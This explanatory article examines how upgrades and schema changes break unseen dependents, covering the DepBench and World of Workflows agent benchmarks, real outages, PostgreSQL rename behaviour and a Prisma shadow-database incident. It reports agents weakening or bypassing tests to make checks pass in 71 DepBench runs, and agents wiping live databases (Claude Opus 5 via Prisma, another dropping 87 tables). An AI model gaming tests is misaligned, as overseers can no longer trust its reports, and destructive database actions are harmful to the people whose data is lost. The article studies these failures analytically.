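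A change is harder to notice when the name stays the same and only the behaviour differs. In version 3.7 of Gremlin, a query engine used by the database ArcadeDB, adding one to the largest whole number that fits in 64 bits returned a result, but in 3.8 it raises an error. Code that adds numbers this way still compiles, and it fails only when a number gets that large. By a common convention, maintainers signal incompatible changes by raising the first part of the version number, but here only the second part changed.

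Packages also depend on other packages. If a project's manifest lists one package and that package needs three more, the installer fetches all four. Many projects keep a lockfile, which records the exact version of each package. Refreshing the lockfile can also change the versions of packages that the manifest doesn't list.

Two packages that each work on their own can also fail together. In June, Craft CMS (2026), which makes website software, reported that a new release of its cloud-hosting package had caused some pages to arrive incomplete. The release relied on an encoding of web addresses that older releases of the company's main package didn't produce. The company withdrew it and promised to specify in future releases which versions of the main package they need.

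### The four conditions for a DepBench task

DepBench, the benchmark in *Update from Hell*, tests whether agents can complete upgrades that require changes to a project's code. The researchers started with 4,660 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) opened by bots such as Dependabot, which watch for new package versions. People had added further changes before the projects accepted them, which suggests that changing the version number alone wasn't enough.

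The researchers split each pull request into three parts: the changes to package versions (*m*), the repair to the project's code (*c*) and the changes to its tests (*t*). They applied different combinations of these parts to the original repository (*b*) and ran the build and tests each time. The symbol ⊕ means "with these changes applied".

| Combination | Required result | In the glob upgrade |
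|---|---|---|
| *b* | Pass | The old code works with glob 8 |
| *b* ⊕ *m* ⊕ *t* | Fail | The old code calls a function that glob 10 doesn't offer under that name |
| *b* ⊕ *m* ⊕ *c* ⊕ *t* | Pass | The repaired code works with glob 10 |
| *b* ⊕ *c* ⊕ *t* | Fail | The repaired code doesn't work with glob 8 |

The last condition removes pull requests in which the repair was unrelated to the upgrade, since such a repair would also pass with the old package. Only 203 pull requests, or 4.4%, met all four conditions. They consist of 68 tasks in JavaScript's npm and yarn ecosystem, 65 in Java, 40 in Go, 20 in Rust and 10 in Python.

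None of the four combinations runs the new package against the project's original tests, so DepBench doesn't measure how often those tests would have missed the break. In js-wacz they would have caught it, because the test file called `glob.sync` too. DepBench hides the repair and the updated tests from the agent. The agent's instructions name the upgrade but not what it will break.

### What the agents missed

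Each agent had an hour per task and could read the package's documentation but not the project's GitHub pages, where it might have found the original repair. The best combination of agent and model, GitHub's Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, solved 100 of the 203 tasks (49.3%).

The software around the model made a large difference. With the same model, Codex solved 99 tasks, OpenCode 81 and Claude Code 70. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 79 to 88, depending on the software, and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 53 to 57. All ten combinations of model and software failed the same 65 tasks. Newer models have since come out, including the GPT-6 models the researchers used to classify the failures, so current agents may well do better.

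The ten combinations produced 1,262 failed runs. The researchers had two models label each one and a third settle disagreements. A run could have several labels, and these were the most common:

- Incomplete migration (36.5%). The agent updated some of the affected code but missed the rest, for example a wrapper (the project's own function around the package's), a helper function or another place that called the package.
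- Wrong behaviour (31.5%). The repaired code ran but did the wrong thing under the new version.
- Wrong diagnosis (28.6%). The agent misidentified what the upgrade had broken.

These shares are approximate because the first two models agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In 71 runs, the agent weakened or bypassed a test, which would make a local check pass without repairing anything.

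Codex and Copilot CLI, both with GPT-5.5, failed the GitLab upgrade because they didn't finish the migration. They changed the wrapper to `int64` but left a helper function that converted the IDs back to `int`, while the hidden tests required `int64` throughout. The repaired program might still have worked in practice, because GitLab's migration guide allows projects to convert the values back to `int`, and Go's two types hold the same range of numbers on a 64-bit computer.

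The same two agents failed the Gremlin upgrade because they added code that preserved the old result of the oversized addition, while the hidden test expected an error. ArcadeDB's existing test expected the old result, so anyone using it as a guide would have failed the hidden test too. But keeping the old result might have been safer for outside programs that query ArcadeDB. DepBench can't account for that because it doesn't include those programs.

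GitLab's guide and Gremlin's upgrade notes describe both changes, so the agents could have read about them in advance. But Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 consulted documentation, release notes or a migration guide in only 18 of its 203 runs. Codex did so in 97 runs and solved one task fewer, so consulting the documentation was evidently not enough. Agents more often inspected the package's code or interface, or ran the tests and worked from the errors.

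The researchers then wrote DepUpgrader, a short set of instructions for the agent. The agent should read the documentation for the exact version it is installing, list each old usage with its replacement, and search the whole repository for old usages, including those inside wrappers. After its last edit, it should run the tests and search again.

With these instructions, Copilot CLI solved 115 tasks instead of 100 (a relative gain of 15.0%, or 7.4 percentage points), and Codex solved 105 instead of 99 (6.1%, or 3.0 points). The original scores come from one run per task, so chance could explain Codex's six extra passes. The researchers also wrote the instructions after studying failures on the same tasks, so the gains could be smaller on new tasks.

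Both DepUpgrader's search and the DepBench benchmark are limited to the repository. An agent could pass every DepBench task and still repeat the online shop agent's mistake of spoiling another team's list of latest sales. DepBench scores measure how well agents find dependents they can read, but not how often they break other teams' systems.

### Upgrades that failed after deployment

Spotify runs nearly 3,000 services and uses a system called Fleet Management to change many of them at once. The system edits the code and opens a pull request in each repository. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) lists package upgrades among the jobs Fleet Management does well. The system merges most changes automatically if they pass its safety checks.

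Singer, Spotify's head of technology, reported that an automated package upgrade in 2026 had passed the company's checks but failed in production and affected users. Spotify published the post, *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, on 16 September.

Singer describes the failure in one sentence, without naming the package, the service or the fault. That sentence also doesn't establish that an agent made the change. Spotify has used agents in Fleet Management for more than a year to make complex changes, but the system could already raise version numbers without them. The incident is good evidence that an upgrade can pass a large company's checks and still harm users, but it doesn't show whether a hidden dependency was the cause.

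In response, Spotify is strengthening its safeguards, expanding its ability to undo changes, and scheduling automated changes for when the team that owns the software is at work. The last two measures are meant for bad upgrades that get past the safeguards. Spotify knew of this risk before the incident, since its earlier post on Fleet Management cited Hyrum's law and described monitoring that could stop a faulty change during deployment.

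The cause of a failure in GitHub Copilot's code-review service is better documented. According to ilert's *Postmortem Library*, a package version was incompatible with the service's environment. About 36,800 review requests failed over 85 minutes, until engineers removed that version. Tests can easily miss this kind of fault if they run in a different environment from the live service.

In another case, an upgrade broke software that didn't use the upgraded package. The Pragmatic Engineer published an engineering team's account of an outage that began when Ubuntu, a version of Linux, installed a routine update on the team's servers. The update restarted the service that manages network connections, which by default deletes any routing rules it didn't create. Amazon's networking software for Kubernetes had created a rule for each group of running programs, so the restart cut all those programs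 off from the network.

The team had to replace all the running programs so that Amazon's software would recreate the rules. The rules were a dependency that a list of packages doesn't contain. Anyone could have listed them on the servers, but the team had no reason to do so for a minor operating-system update.

### The outages of November 2026

A run of outages in the United States in mid-November 2026 also drew attention to upgrades. AI models have been finding security flaws much faster than people did, and companies are hurrying to install fixes before attackers can exploit the flaws. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

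Officials linked the outages to this rush. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reported that Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks and said companies were patching flaws "on much larger scale" than before. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that badly installed patches were linked to the outages at several banks and at the National Security Agency (NSA). Forlini also cites a Washington Sun report that bank chief executives and the NSA had given Congress the same explanation.

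Several of the organisations gave other causes, some of which Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, collected.

| Outage | Cause given by the organisation or its contractor | Who linked it to patches |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email, 12–13 November | A Windows defect, exposed by heavy load | Clayton, in a general remark |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | Incompatible routers | Clayton, in a general remark |
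| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | An internal software bug | Warner's office, which referred to "banking outages" |
| United Airlines, 16 November | A technology problem | Clayton, in a general remark |
| NSA internal network, 17 November | A technical problem | Warner's office |

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) is the most detailed of the outage accounts. It traces the outage to a defect in how Windows was set up on the gateway servers for Exchange Online, the company's email service. Maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, Microsoft had moved traffic from its Teams chat service onto the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal, but with the defect it made servers stop responding. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026).

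Microsoft's preliminary review had linked the outage to a software fix for the gateways, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026). The fix seems to have contributed, but Microsoft had begun releasing it months earlier, so it wasn't rushed out that week. Haste might still explain why nobody found the defect earlier. Microsoft's explanation depends on a fault in the gateways, and the company doesn't attribute the outage to an unknown dependent.

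L3Harris, the FAA's network contractor, blamed the agency's outage on two types of router that couldn't work together. A recent switch of one telecom circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse, and a flood of messages then overwhelmed the network. If this account is right, the outage didn't involve a software patch. Hanson (2026) reported in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the instability reached 17 of the agency's 22 en route control centres and that air traffic didn't resume until 8:15 that evening.

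According to L3Harris, this happened despite years of testing, so the fibre upgrade may have broken equipment whose link to that circuit nobody had recognised. That would make it the most likely hidden dependency among the November outages, but the evidence isn't firm enough to call it one. L3Harris has an interest in how people explain the failure. Burke (2026) reported in *L3Harris Technologies* that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which supplied one of the devices, responded that its device had worked exactly as configured. EconoTimes reported in *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) that, according to a person familiar with the inquiry, the cause had not been finally determined.

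The evidence that hurried patches caused outages is strongest for the banks and the NSA, though it comes from second-hand statements, not published post-mortems. Chase's explanation doesn't contradict it, since a patch can introduce a bug. Clayton's broader claim fits Microsoft and the FAA less well. The timing of the outages also doesn't show that they had a common cause. Downdetector, which collects complaints about websites and apps, received nearly 6 million US reports in the week ending 16 November, the most in a year. But it counted only three major outages over the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

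Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that someone approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". This describes the problem of hidden dependencies well, but Shah was speaking generally, and none of the official statements names a system that a patch broke through a connection its installers didn't know about. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance offered a simpler explanation, that staff don't always have time to test every update. Waiting until they have time would leave known flaws open to attackers.

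## Database schema changes that break unseen readers

A schema migration passes a project's own change on to every program that reads the database, whereas a package upgrade brings someone else's change into the project. In the online shop, the agent renamed the column `total` to `total_with_tax`, which broke the invoice script and the dashboard's revenue chart. The same rename would have different effects on other programs that read the column.

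### One rename and five readers

Suppose the shop uses PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, and the column has two more readers. The accountant's spreadsheet loads `order_summary`, a *view*, or stored query that programs can read like a table. A copying tool also sends every change in the orders table to a data warehouse, a separate database for analysis, and the dashboard uses that copy to draw a second chart, which shows monthly revenue.

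The rename takes one line, and PostgreSQL confirms it by repeating the name of the command:

```
shop=> ALTER TABLE orders RENAME COLUMN total TO total_with_tax;
ALTER TABLE
```

The orders service fails until its new code is running. The view keeps working because PostgreSQL stores its column references as internal identifiers instead of names. CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL consultancy, demonstrated this by renaming a column from `price` to `produce_price`. The view's stored query changed to `produce_price AS price`, so programs that used the view still found a column called `price`. The accountant's spreadsheet likewise still finds its `total` column.

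The invoice script sends its query as text, with the old name in it:

```
shop=> SELECT id, email, total FROM orders WHERE order_date = CURRENT_DATE;
ERROR:  column "total" does not exist
```

The dashboard's original revenue chart fails with the same error. The orders repository's tests miss both failures, but each program stops and reports what is wrong, and someone in finance will ask why no invoices went out. A program can also hide the error. For example, if the dashboard's code replaces any failed query with a zero, the chart shows a day without sales.

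What happens to the monthly chart depends on the copying tool. Many such tools process a rename as the removal of one column and the addition of another. According to Fivetran's *Why Do Deleted Source Columns Still Appear in the Destination?*, the company's copying service usually keeps a removed column and its old values in the copy, and from then on fills the column with NULL, the database's marker for a missing value. PipelineWise's *Schema Changes* describes another tool that leaves the old column in place.

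Suppose the shop sells €10,000 of goods a day and the agent renames the column on the evening of 10 June. SQL's `SUM` function skips NULLs, so the chart's June total stops growing at €100,000. By the end of the month it is €200,000 too low, and no program has reported an error. An average order value would look even more normal, because `AVG` also skips NULLs and would keep returning the average for the first ten days. With some connectors, Fivetran replaces the old values with NULL as well. That damages the copy more, but it empties the whole chart, which people are more likely to notice.

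Other tools stop instead. Databricks' *SAAS_CONNECTOR_SCHEMA_CHANGE_ERROR error condition* describes an error for when columns appear and disappear at the same time, and suggests a rename as the likely reason. PostgreSQL's *Restrictions* explains that logical replication, the database's own copying feature, doesn't pass on schema changes. *Re: Logical replication disabled*, a mailing-list reply (Khan, 2024), shows the resulting error, which names the columns missing from the copy. The monthly chart would go out of date, but an administrator would know where to look for the problem.

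### What PostgreSQL's catalogue records

PostgreSQL keeps a *catalogue*, a set of internal tables that describe everything in the database. One of them, `pg_depend`, records which objects depend on which others. This query lists the views that use the orders table:

```
shop=> SELECT DISTINCT pg_rewrite.ev_class::regclass AS dependent_view
       FROM pg_depend JOIN pg_rewrite ON pg_rewrite.oid = pg_depend.objid
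       WHERE pg_depend.refobjid = 'orders'::regclass;

 dependent_view
----------------
 order_summary
```

Views can draw on other views, so CYBERTEC gives a longer query that follows the whole chain.

PostgreSQL uses these records when someone tries to remove something. If the agent later decided to drop the column, PostgreSQL would reject the command because of the view:

```
shop=> ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN total_with_tax;
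ERROR:  cannot drop column total_with_tax of table orders because other objects depend on it
DETAIL:  view order_summary depends on column total_with_tax of table orders
HINT:  Use DROP ... CASCADE to drop the dependent objects too.
```

With `CASCADE`, the same command succeeds:

```
shop=> ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN total_with_tax CASCADE;
NOTICE:  drop cascades to view order_summary
ALTER TABLE
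```

The accountant's view is now gone, along with anything in the database that depended on it. An agent trying to get a migration to run could easily mistake the error message's hint for the solution. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes the same problem with other database tools, whose error messages name the option that overrides a warning. In one case, an agent asked to deal with a single field dropped 87 tables because its settings pointed to a live database.

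PostgreSQL's *Dependency Tracking* suggests checking what `CASCADE` would remove by running the drop command without it and reading the details. This is risky because PostgreSQL drops the column if no recorded object depends on it. It's safer to run the command inside a transaction and end with `ROLLBACK`, which undoes the drop, although other programs may have to wait for the table until then.

The catalogue misses some dependencies even within the database. If a function's body is quoted text, PostgreSQL records the types of its inputs and results but not the tables it reads. A function that looked up `total` this way would fail the next time a program called it. PostgreSQL does record those tables for functions written in the newer SQL-standard style, because it parses the body when it creates the function. Business software may also run its own rules when a record changes, and those rules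 can rely on a column too.

The catalogue's larger gap is programs outside the database. The invoice script connects, sends a query and disconnects, and the catalogue keeps no record of it. A successful drop therefore means only that no recorded object inside the database needed the column. Without the accountant's view, PostgreSQL would have dropped the column at the first attempt, even though the invoice script was due to run that night.

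Views could narrow this gap if outside programs read them instead of the tables, but people find it annoying when the database rejects their commands. A commenter on CYBERTEC's tutorial says their organisation has banned nearly all views because they block changes to tables. Its programs presumably query the tables directly, where the catalogue can't help.

### Renaming a column in stages

The usual way to avoid a sudden break is called *expand and contract*. The team first adds the new column beside the old one and removes the old one only after the readers have moved. RisingWave's *Handling Debezium Schema Evolution in Real-Time Pipelines* recommends it as the safest way to rename a column without downtime, and lists four steps. It helps to split the last one in two, because they affect a forgotten reader in different ways:

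| Step | What happens in the shop | Effect on an invoice script that nobody moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the new column | `ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN total_with_tax numeric;` | None |
| 2. Write to both | The orders service saves each total in both columns, and a one-off command copies the older totals across | None |
| 3. Move the readers | Each team changes its queries to use `total_with_tax` | None, because `total` is still up to date |
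| 4. Stop using the old column | The orders service no longer fills in `total` | It runs, but finds no amount for new orders |
| 5. Remove the old column | `ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN total;` | It stops with an error |

The first three steps are safe for almost any reader, except one that breaks when a table gains a column. They also protect the orders service, since its old and new code can both run during the release. The agent could carry out the first two steps within its own repository and database, then leave the old column in place. The shop would have two columns for the same figure for a while, and they could differ if another program wrote to only one of them.

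The method doesn't identify the readers. RisingWave's third step is to update "all consumers", which works only if someone has a list of them. If the invoice script isn't on the list, it still fails at step 4 or 5, later than it would have with a plain rename. Step 4 can also make the failure worse, because the script might email customers invoices with a blank amount, whereas a plain rename would stop it from sending any. A long pause between the last two steps looks cautious but gives the script more nights to send those invoices. A trial removal of the old column would make the script fail with a visible error while the change was still easy to reverse.

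### Query logs, lineage and contracts

PostgreSQL can supply part of the missing list if someone has switched on an optional module called `pg_stat_statements`, which counts the queries it receives. The agent could search it for the column's name:

```
shop=> SELECT userid::regrole, calls, query FROM pg_stat_statements
       WHERE query LIKE '%total%';

   userid   | calls | query
------------+-------+----------------------------------------------------------
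 orders_app | 41250 | INSERT INTO orders (id, email, total) VALUES ($1, $2, $3)
 dashboard  |  8640 | SELECT order_date, sum(total) FROM orders GROUP BY order_date
 finance    |    30 | SELECT id, email, total FROM orders WHERE order_date = ...
```

This reveals the invoice script without any access to the finance team's code. But the list has gaps:

- By default, the module keeps 5,000 different queries and discards the least used when it runs out of room. An annual tax export is among the first to go.
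- A program that asks for every column with `SELECT *` never mentions `total`.
- The module records a login, so if several programs share one, the agent can't tell them apart.
- Many copying tools read the database's internal log of changes instead of sending queries. They don't appear in the list, and neither do the people who use the copy.

*Data lineage*, a record of which tables and columns feed which others, covers the last of these better. Tools build this record by parsing the queries in a data pipeline or by having each job report what it reads and writes. In the shop, lineage could trace the monthly chart to the copied table and from there to `orders`. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) describes lineage as central to diagnosis because the symptom of a pipeline failure usually appears several steps from its cause.

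Lineage tracking covers only the programs that report to it. The invoice script runs from an ordinary scheduler and doesn't report to it, and the accountant may have pasted figures from the view into another spreadsheet. People can fill these gaps by hand, but *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026) notes that catalogues of a company's data take a lot of work to build and maintain.

A *data contract* is one team's promise to others that certain columns will keep their names, types and meaning. Software may check changes against the contract before they go out. The contract can protect a reader that nobody has identified, because it applies no matter who uses the data. Debezium is a tool that turns database changes into a stream of messages. RisingWave describes using it with a central registry that stores the message format and rejects any new format that breaks the chosen compatibility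 rule.

These rules can still let a rename through. In Avro, a common message format, a rename amounts to removing one field and adding another. If both fields may be empty, even `FULL`, the strictest of the three rules RisingWave lists, allows it. A program that still uses the old format then receives an empty `total` and no error. A check on names and types also wouldn't catch a change of meaning, for example if `total` kept its name but began to include tax. A contract for the message stream doesn't protect the invoice script, which reads the table directly.

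### Studies of schema changes

Researchers have mostly studied the readers that are easiest to find, those in the same repository as the schema. Qiu, Li and Su (2013) examined how schemas and code changed together in ten open-source applications. *An Empirical Study on the Characteristics of Database Access Bugs* (2024) summarises their findings that schemas change often and that the changes require substantial edits to the code. It also cites work by Chen and colleagues on code that treats a column as an object's attribute, such as `order.total`. Developers change this code more often than other code, and in more scattered places.

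*Verifying Equivalence of Database-Driven Applications* (2017) looked at 100 web applications built with Ruby on Rails, a framework that makes schema changes easy to trace. Every application had changed its schema, about 28 times on average. All of them had added tables or columns, which usually requires only minor edits, but structural changes meant rewriting much more of the code. These studies show that migrations are routine and that code has to change with them, but they looked only at the applications' own code, so they can't show how often a migration breaks an invoice script in another team's repository.

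Research on data pipelines comes closer to this problem, since one team's job often reads another team's output. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* attributes a large fraction of pipeline errors to schema changes between two steps. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* lists schema changes as one of six recurring kinds of failure and says the teams that make them often give no notice. Both papers base these claims on earlier work, and neither gives a count of broken readers.

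*Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) points out that bad data in a recurring pipeline tends to cause no error, so a prediction model may keep running on columns that have filled up with NULLs. It proposes generating checks automatically from the pipeline's previous runs. Such a check could flag the shop's copied `total` the first time it arrived empty. Nobody would need to know about the rename, but the check would detect the problem only after the rename had happened.

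Tests of agents have focused on moving whole databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) compared a language model alone, fixed rules alone, and an agent that combined the two.

| | Agent | Model alone | Rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted tasks | 91.9% | 90.5% | 14.2% |
| Results at least 90% similar in structure to a human's version | 426 | 379 | 142 |
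| Results that PostgreSQL installed or ran | 284 | 275 | 6 |

Each approach had only one run, so the small lead in accepted tasks could be chance. The acceptance rate is also a weak measure of whether the result works, since most tasks got no further than checks that don't run the code. This was partly because they needed other parts of the database that were missing. Similar structure also doesn't guarantee the same behaviour.

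*Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) reports that a program that simply copied the answer to the most similar earlier task did better on Oracle-to-PostgreSQL tasks than every system that used a language model. Migration work is repetitive, so copying can solve many tasks. A good score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that an agent understands what its change will do, and neither test measures the effect on outside programs.

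An agent might not be able to repair the damage afterwards. *DiagDBench* (2026) tested eight agents on diagnosing and fixing faults in databases. The best, which used GPT-6 Astra, scored 56.24 out of 100, and all but one of the others scored below 47 on each database program they supported. The shop's agent would have a harder task, because the errors would appear in the finance team's logs and the database would be working normally.

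### The live database that Prisma emptied

On 28 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wiped a live database while repairing its schema, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*. The database belonged to a developer's personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's account from Reddit. The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages and had connected Claude Code directly to the live database at Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL. The agent had permission to run commands and fix schema and content problems.

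The project used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure from files in the code. To plan a migration, older versions of Prisma need a *shadow database*, a second, temporary database described in Prisma's *About the shadow database*. Prisma empties it, replays the project's saved migrations in order, and uses the result to work out what structure the real database should have. Prisma normally creates and deletes the shadow database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to give Prisma the address of a database to use.

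Claude ran `prisma migrate diff` with the address of the live database. Prisma wiped the database without a confirmation prompt, then began rebuilding the tables from an out-of-date folder of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables, which held nearly 130 entries about software tools, settings for 21 comparison pages, user accounts and reviews. Prisma did not recreate two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, because the saved migrations had never included them. Claude stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it was to blame. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

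The agent confused a live database with a disposable one. No hidden reader was involved, so a complete list of readers would not have prevented the mistake. The website, which was the database's known user, lost its data, whereas the shop's invoice script loses only the name it uses to find its data. The agent could have found the warning in Prisma's documentation that using the same address for the main and shadow databases might delete everything. The accounts don't establish whether the agent mistook the live database for a test copy or misunderstood what Prisma does with a shadow database.

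The command's name probably contributed to the mistake, since it sounds as harmless as `kubectl diff` or `terraform plan`. People have made the same mistake. On Railway's forum, yousefnijim reported losing the data in 37 tables this way (*Production PostgreSQL data wiped*), and azarapersi reported having no tables left (*Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*). Both described passing the live address as their own error. A third customer, bushmasterhtps, found only Prisma's record of past migrations left (*Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*).

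Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a related case in which a Prisma command used the live database's address from a settings file in an agent's working folder, though the agent never looked for the address. The company's automated release process could run only two safe Prisma commands, but that restriction didn't apply to the agent's session.

Since version 6.15, Prisma has blocked its most destructive commands when it detects an agent, until a person consents. On 17 July, eleven days before the incident, Prisma (2026) announced that the check now also covered `prisma db push --accept-data-loss`. The check evidently didn't prevent the July deletion, although the accounts don't give the version the project used.

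Prisma 8 removes the shadow database. According to Madden, who writes for the company and is promoting the new version, Prisma 8 plans a migration by comparing two versions of a "contract", a file that lists everything the application needs from the database. Each database carries a marker showing which version of the contract it matches, and a migration won't run on a database with the wrong marker. These changes should prevent a repeat of the July mistake through Prisma's own commands, but Madden acknowledges that an agent with the database password can still bypass them.

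Prisma's checks wouldn't protect the shop's invoices, because its contract covers only one application. The agent would update the contract and the orders service together. Prisma would check that the old column existed before the rename and the new one after it, and both checks would pass.

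## Hidden workflows in a business system: the World of Workflows experiment

A schema migration can break programs that read a database from outside. In many business systems, editing one record can also trigger automatic changes to others in the same database. For example, companies use ServiceNow's software to manage IT requests, equipment and staff accounts. They can write their own *business rules*, which are scripts that run when someone opens, adds, changes or deletes a record or searches a table. A rule can fill in other fields, update related records or block the change. By default, rules ignore access restrictions, so an agent's edit can alter records the agent isn't allowed to open.

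Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, tested how well agents work in such a system when they can't see its rules. They used a free practice copy of ServiceNow filled with made-up data. It had more than 4,000 business rules and 55 *workflows*, which are automated processes with several steps. The agents had 108 tools for reading and changing records. The 234 tasks came in four groups:

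- In 50 long tasks, the agent followed instructions that took 13 actions on average while obeying stated constraints, such as never giving a user more than three active incidents.
- In 50 review tasks, a model read through a finished series of actions and had to name the constraint that had been broken and the action responsible.
- In 67 tasks, a model received a series of actions and predicted the resulting database changes.
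- In another 67, it received the database changes and worked out the actions.

The agents knew the constraints, but the software didn't enforce them, so a forbidden action could still succeed.

### Two assignments that undo themselves

In the paper's main example, a constraint forbids giving anyone equipment that requires a higher clearance than they have. A clearance workflow runs when someone's equipment changes, and lowers their clearance by one level if they have more than three items. A removal workflow runs when someone's clearance changes, and takes away any item that requires a higher clearance than they now have.

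Suppose a user has clearance level 3 and three items that require only level 1. The agent has to assign two more items, D and E, which both require level 3. It assigns D, so the user now has four items. The clearance workflow then lowers the user to level 2, and the removal workflow takes D away because it requires level 3. The agent sees only that its request succeeded.

The agent then assigns E. This request also succeeds, but it breaks the constraint because the user is now at level 2. The user has four items again, so the clearance drops to level 1 and E disappears. After two success messages, the user has the original three items and has lost two levels of clearance.

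### What the agents saw, and how the researchers scored them

Gupta and colleagues ran the long tasks with two views of the system. In one, the agent got ordinary tool responses, meaning a success message, an error or the data it had asked for. In the other, it also got a log of the database changes that followed each action, including those made by workflows. After the assignment of D, the log would look roughly like this:

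```
table       column            old value   new value
alm_asset   assigned_to                   User X
sys_user    clearance_level   3           2
alm_asset   assigned_to       User X
```

The log doesn't record which workflow caused a change. In the format the paper gives, it doesn't show which record changed either, so the second line shows that somebody's clearance fell but not whose. Logs can also be long. In one of the paper's examples, a single update produced 88 entries across four tables, even though the researchers had left out tables that mostly hold background settings.

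The long tasks had two scores. For each task *u*, *G*(*u*) is 1 if the agent reached the goal or correctly reported that it was impossible, and 0 otherwise. *V*(*u*) is 1 if the agent broke a constraint, and 0 otherwise. Over *N* tasks:

success = (1/*N*) Σ *G*(*u*)

success without a violation = (1/*N*) Σ *G*(*u*) × (1 − *V*(*u*))

Many tests of business agents use only something like the first score. For example, the checks in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) confirm that the requested result exists, but not that everything else stayed the same. *Agent-Diff* (2026) is stricter, because it compares the whole database before and after a task and checks whether the differences match the changes the task should have caused.

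The second score may still miss some violations. Gupta and colleagues describe *V* as covering the whole run, but their formula uses only the final state of the database. In the example above, the final state contains no forbidden assignment because the removal workflow took E away. *AgenTest* (2026) tested three business agents and found that checking only the final state would miss about 60% of the runs in which an agent broke a business rule.

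### More clean successes, but about as many violations

| Model | Success, tool responses | Success, with logs | Without a violation, tool responses | Without a violation, with logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 32% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 42% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 58% | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 8% | 14% |

Each of the 50 tasks is worth two percentage points, so GPT-5.1 went from one clean success to seven, and Sonnet 4.5 from two to 15. The tasks are also variations on only ten templates. But all four models improved on both scores, so the logs probably helped. They also raised the cost per task, from $0.14 to $0.41 for GPT-5.1 and from $1.79 to $3.60 for Sonnet 4.5.

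The combined results for the four models are less encouraging, because logs hardly changed the number of successful runs that broke a constraint. Without logs, the models reached the goal in 59 of 200 runs and broke a constraint in 49 of those. With logs, they reached it in 84 and broke a constraint in 47 of those, so the number of successes without a violation rose from 10 to 37.

These rates don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary office work. The researchers built every template around a violation that hidden workflows would trigger, and told agents to follow the instructions in order instead of skipping to the end result. Some tasks were impossible to complete without breaking a constraint. The researchers asked agents in the prompt to report such cases, but no model identified any.

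Logs made a larger difference in the review tasks. Models named the right constraint and action in 4% to 6% of cases with tool responses alone, and in 24% to 42% with logs. When there was only one violation to find, logs raised accuracy from 10–20% to 70–80%. Models had more trouble with combined violations, where they had to read an average of 109,000 tokens (short pieces of text), about twice as many as in the simpler cases.

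### How poorly models predicted the changes

Gupta and colleagues scored predictions of database changes by dividing the number of correct predictions by the number of different changes in either the prediction or the real log. A prediction counts as correct only if the table, column, old value and new value all match. If an action causes ten changes and a model predicts five, three of them correctly, the score is 3 / (10 + 5 − 3) = 25%.

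GPT-5.1 averaged 18% on this measure, and Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 each averaged 22%. Scores were 22% to 32% for a single action but 13% to 15% for a series of five. The models predicted every change correctly 5% to 9% of the time. When they worked backwards from changes to actions, they chose the right tool in about 80% of cases but got both the tool and all its inputs right in 18% to 28%.

### Poor understanding or missing information?

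Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models have "dynamics blindness" and cannot simulate how the system will respond. But the rules were hidden, so no model could tell apart two companies that differed only in their hidden workflows, as with the two shops in Zhao and colleagues' argument.

The scoring also penalised mistakes that had little to do with side effects:

- For the first action in a series, models had to give the old values without seeing the initial state of the database. The researchers acknowledge that this could explain why no model predicted a single action's changes perfectly.
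- Writing "0" where the log had "False" counted as an error.
- Models often gave a username where the answer key had ServiceNow's internal ID. This accounted for 73.5% of failures on the user ID field, according to the paper's appendix. (The main text calls it 73.5% of all errors.) On the incident ID field, 91.2% of failures came from giving the incident's number. The paper's own description of the tool for updating incidents accepts an "Incident ID or sys_id", so some of those actions might have worked.

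A better test is to show models the rules and see whether they improve. Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, did this with CascadeBench, a benchmark that runs on ServiceNow but uses invented tables that models can't have seen in training. They compared models that had no rules, models that could look up the rules with read-only queries, and models that received all the relevant rules in the prompt. The scores use the same strict measure:

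| Model | No rules | Looked up the rules | Received the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 32.1% | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 32.0% | 40.5% |
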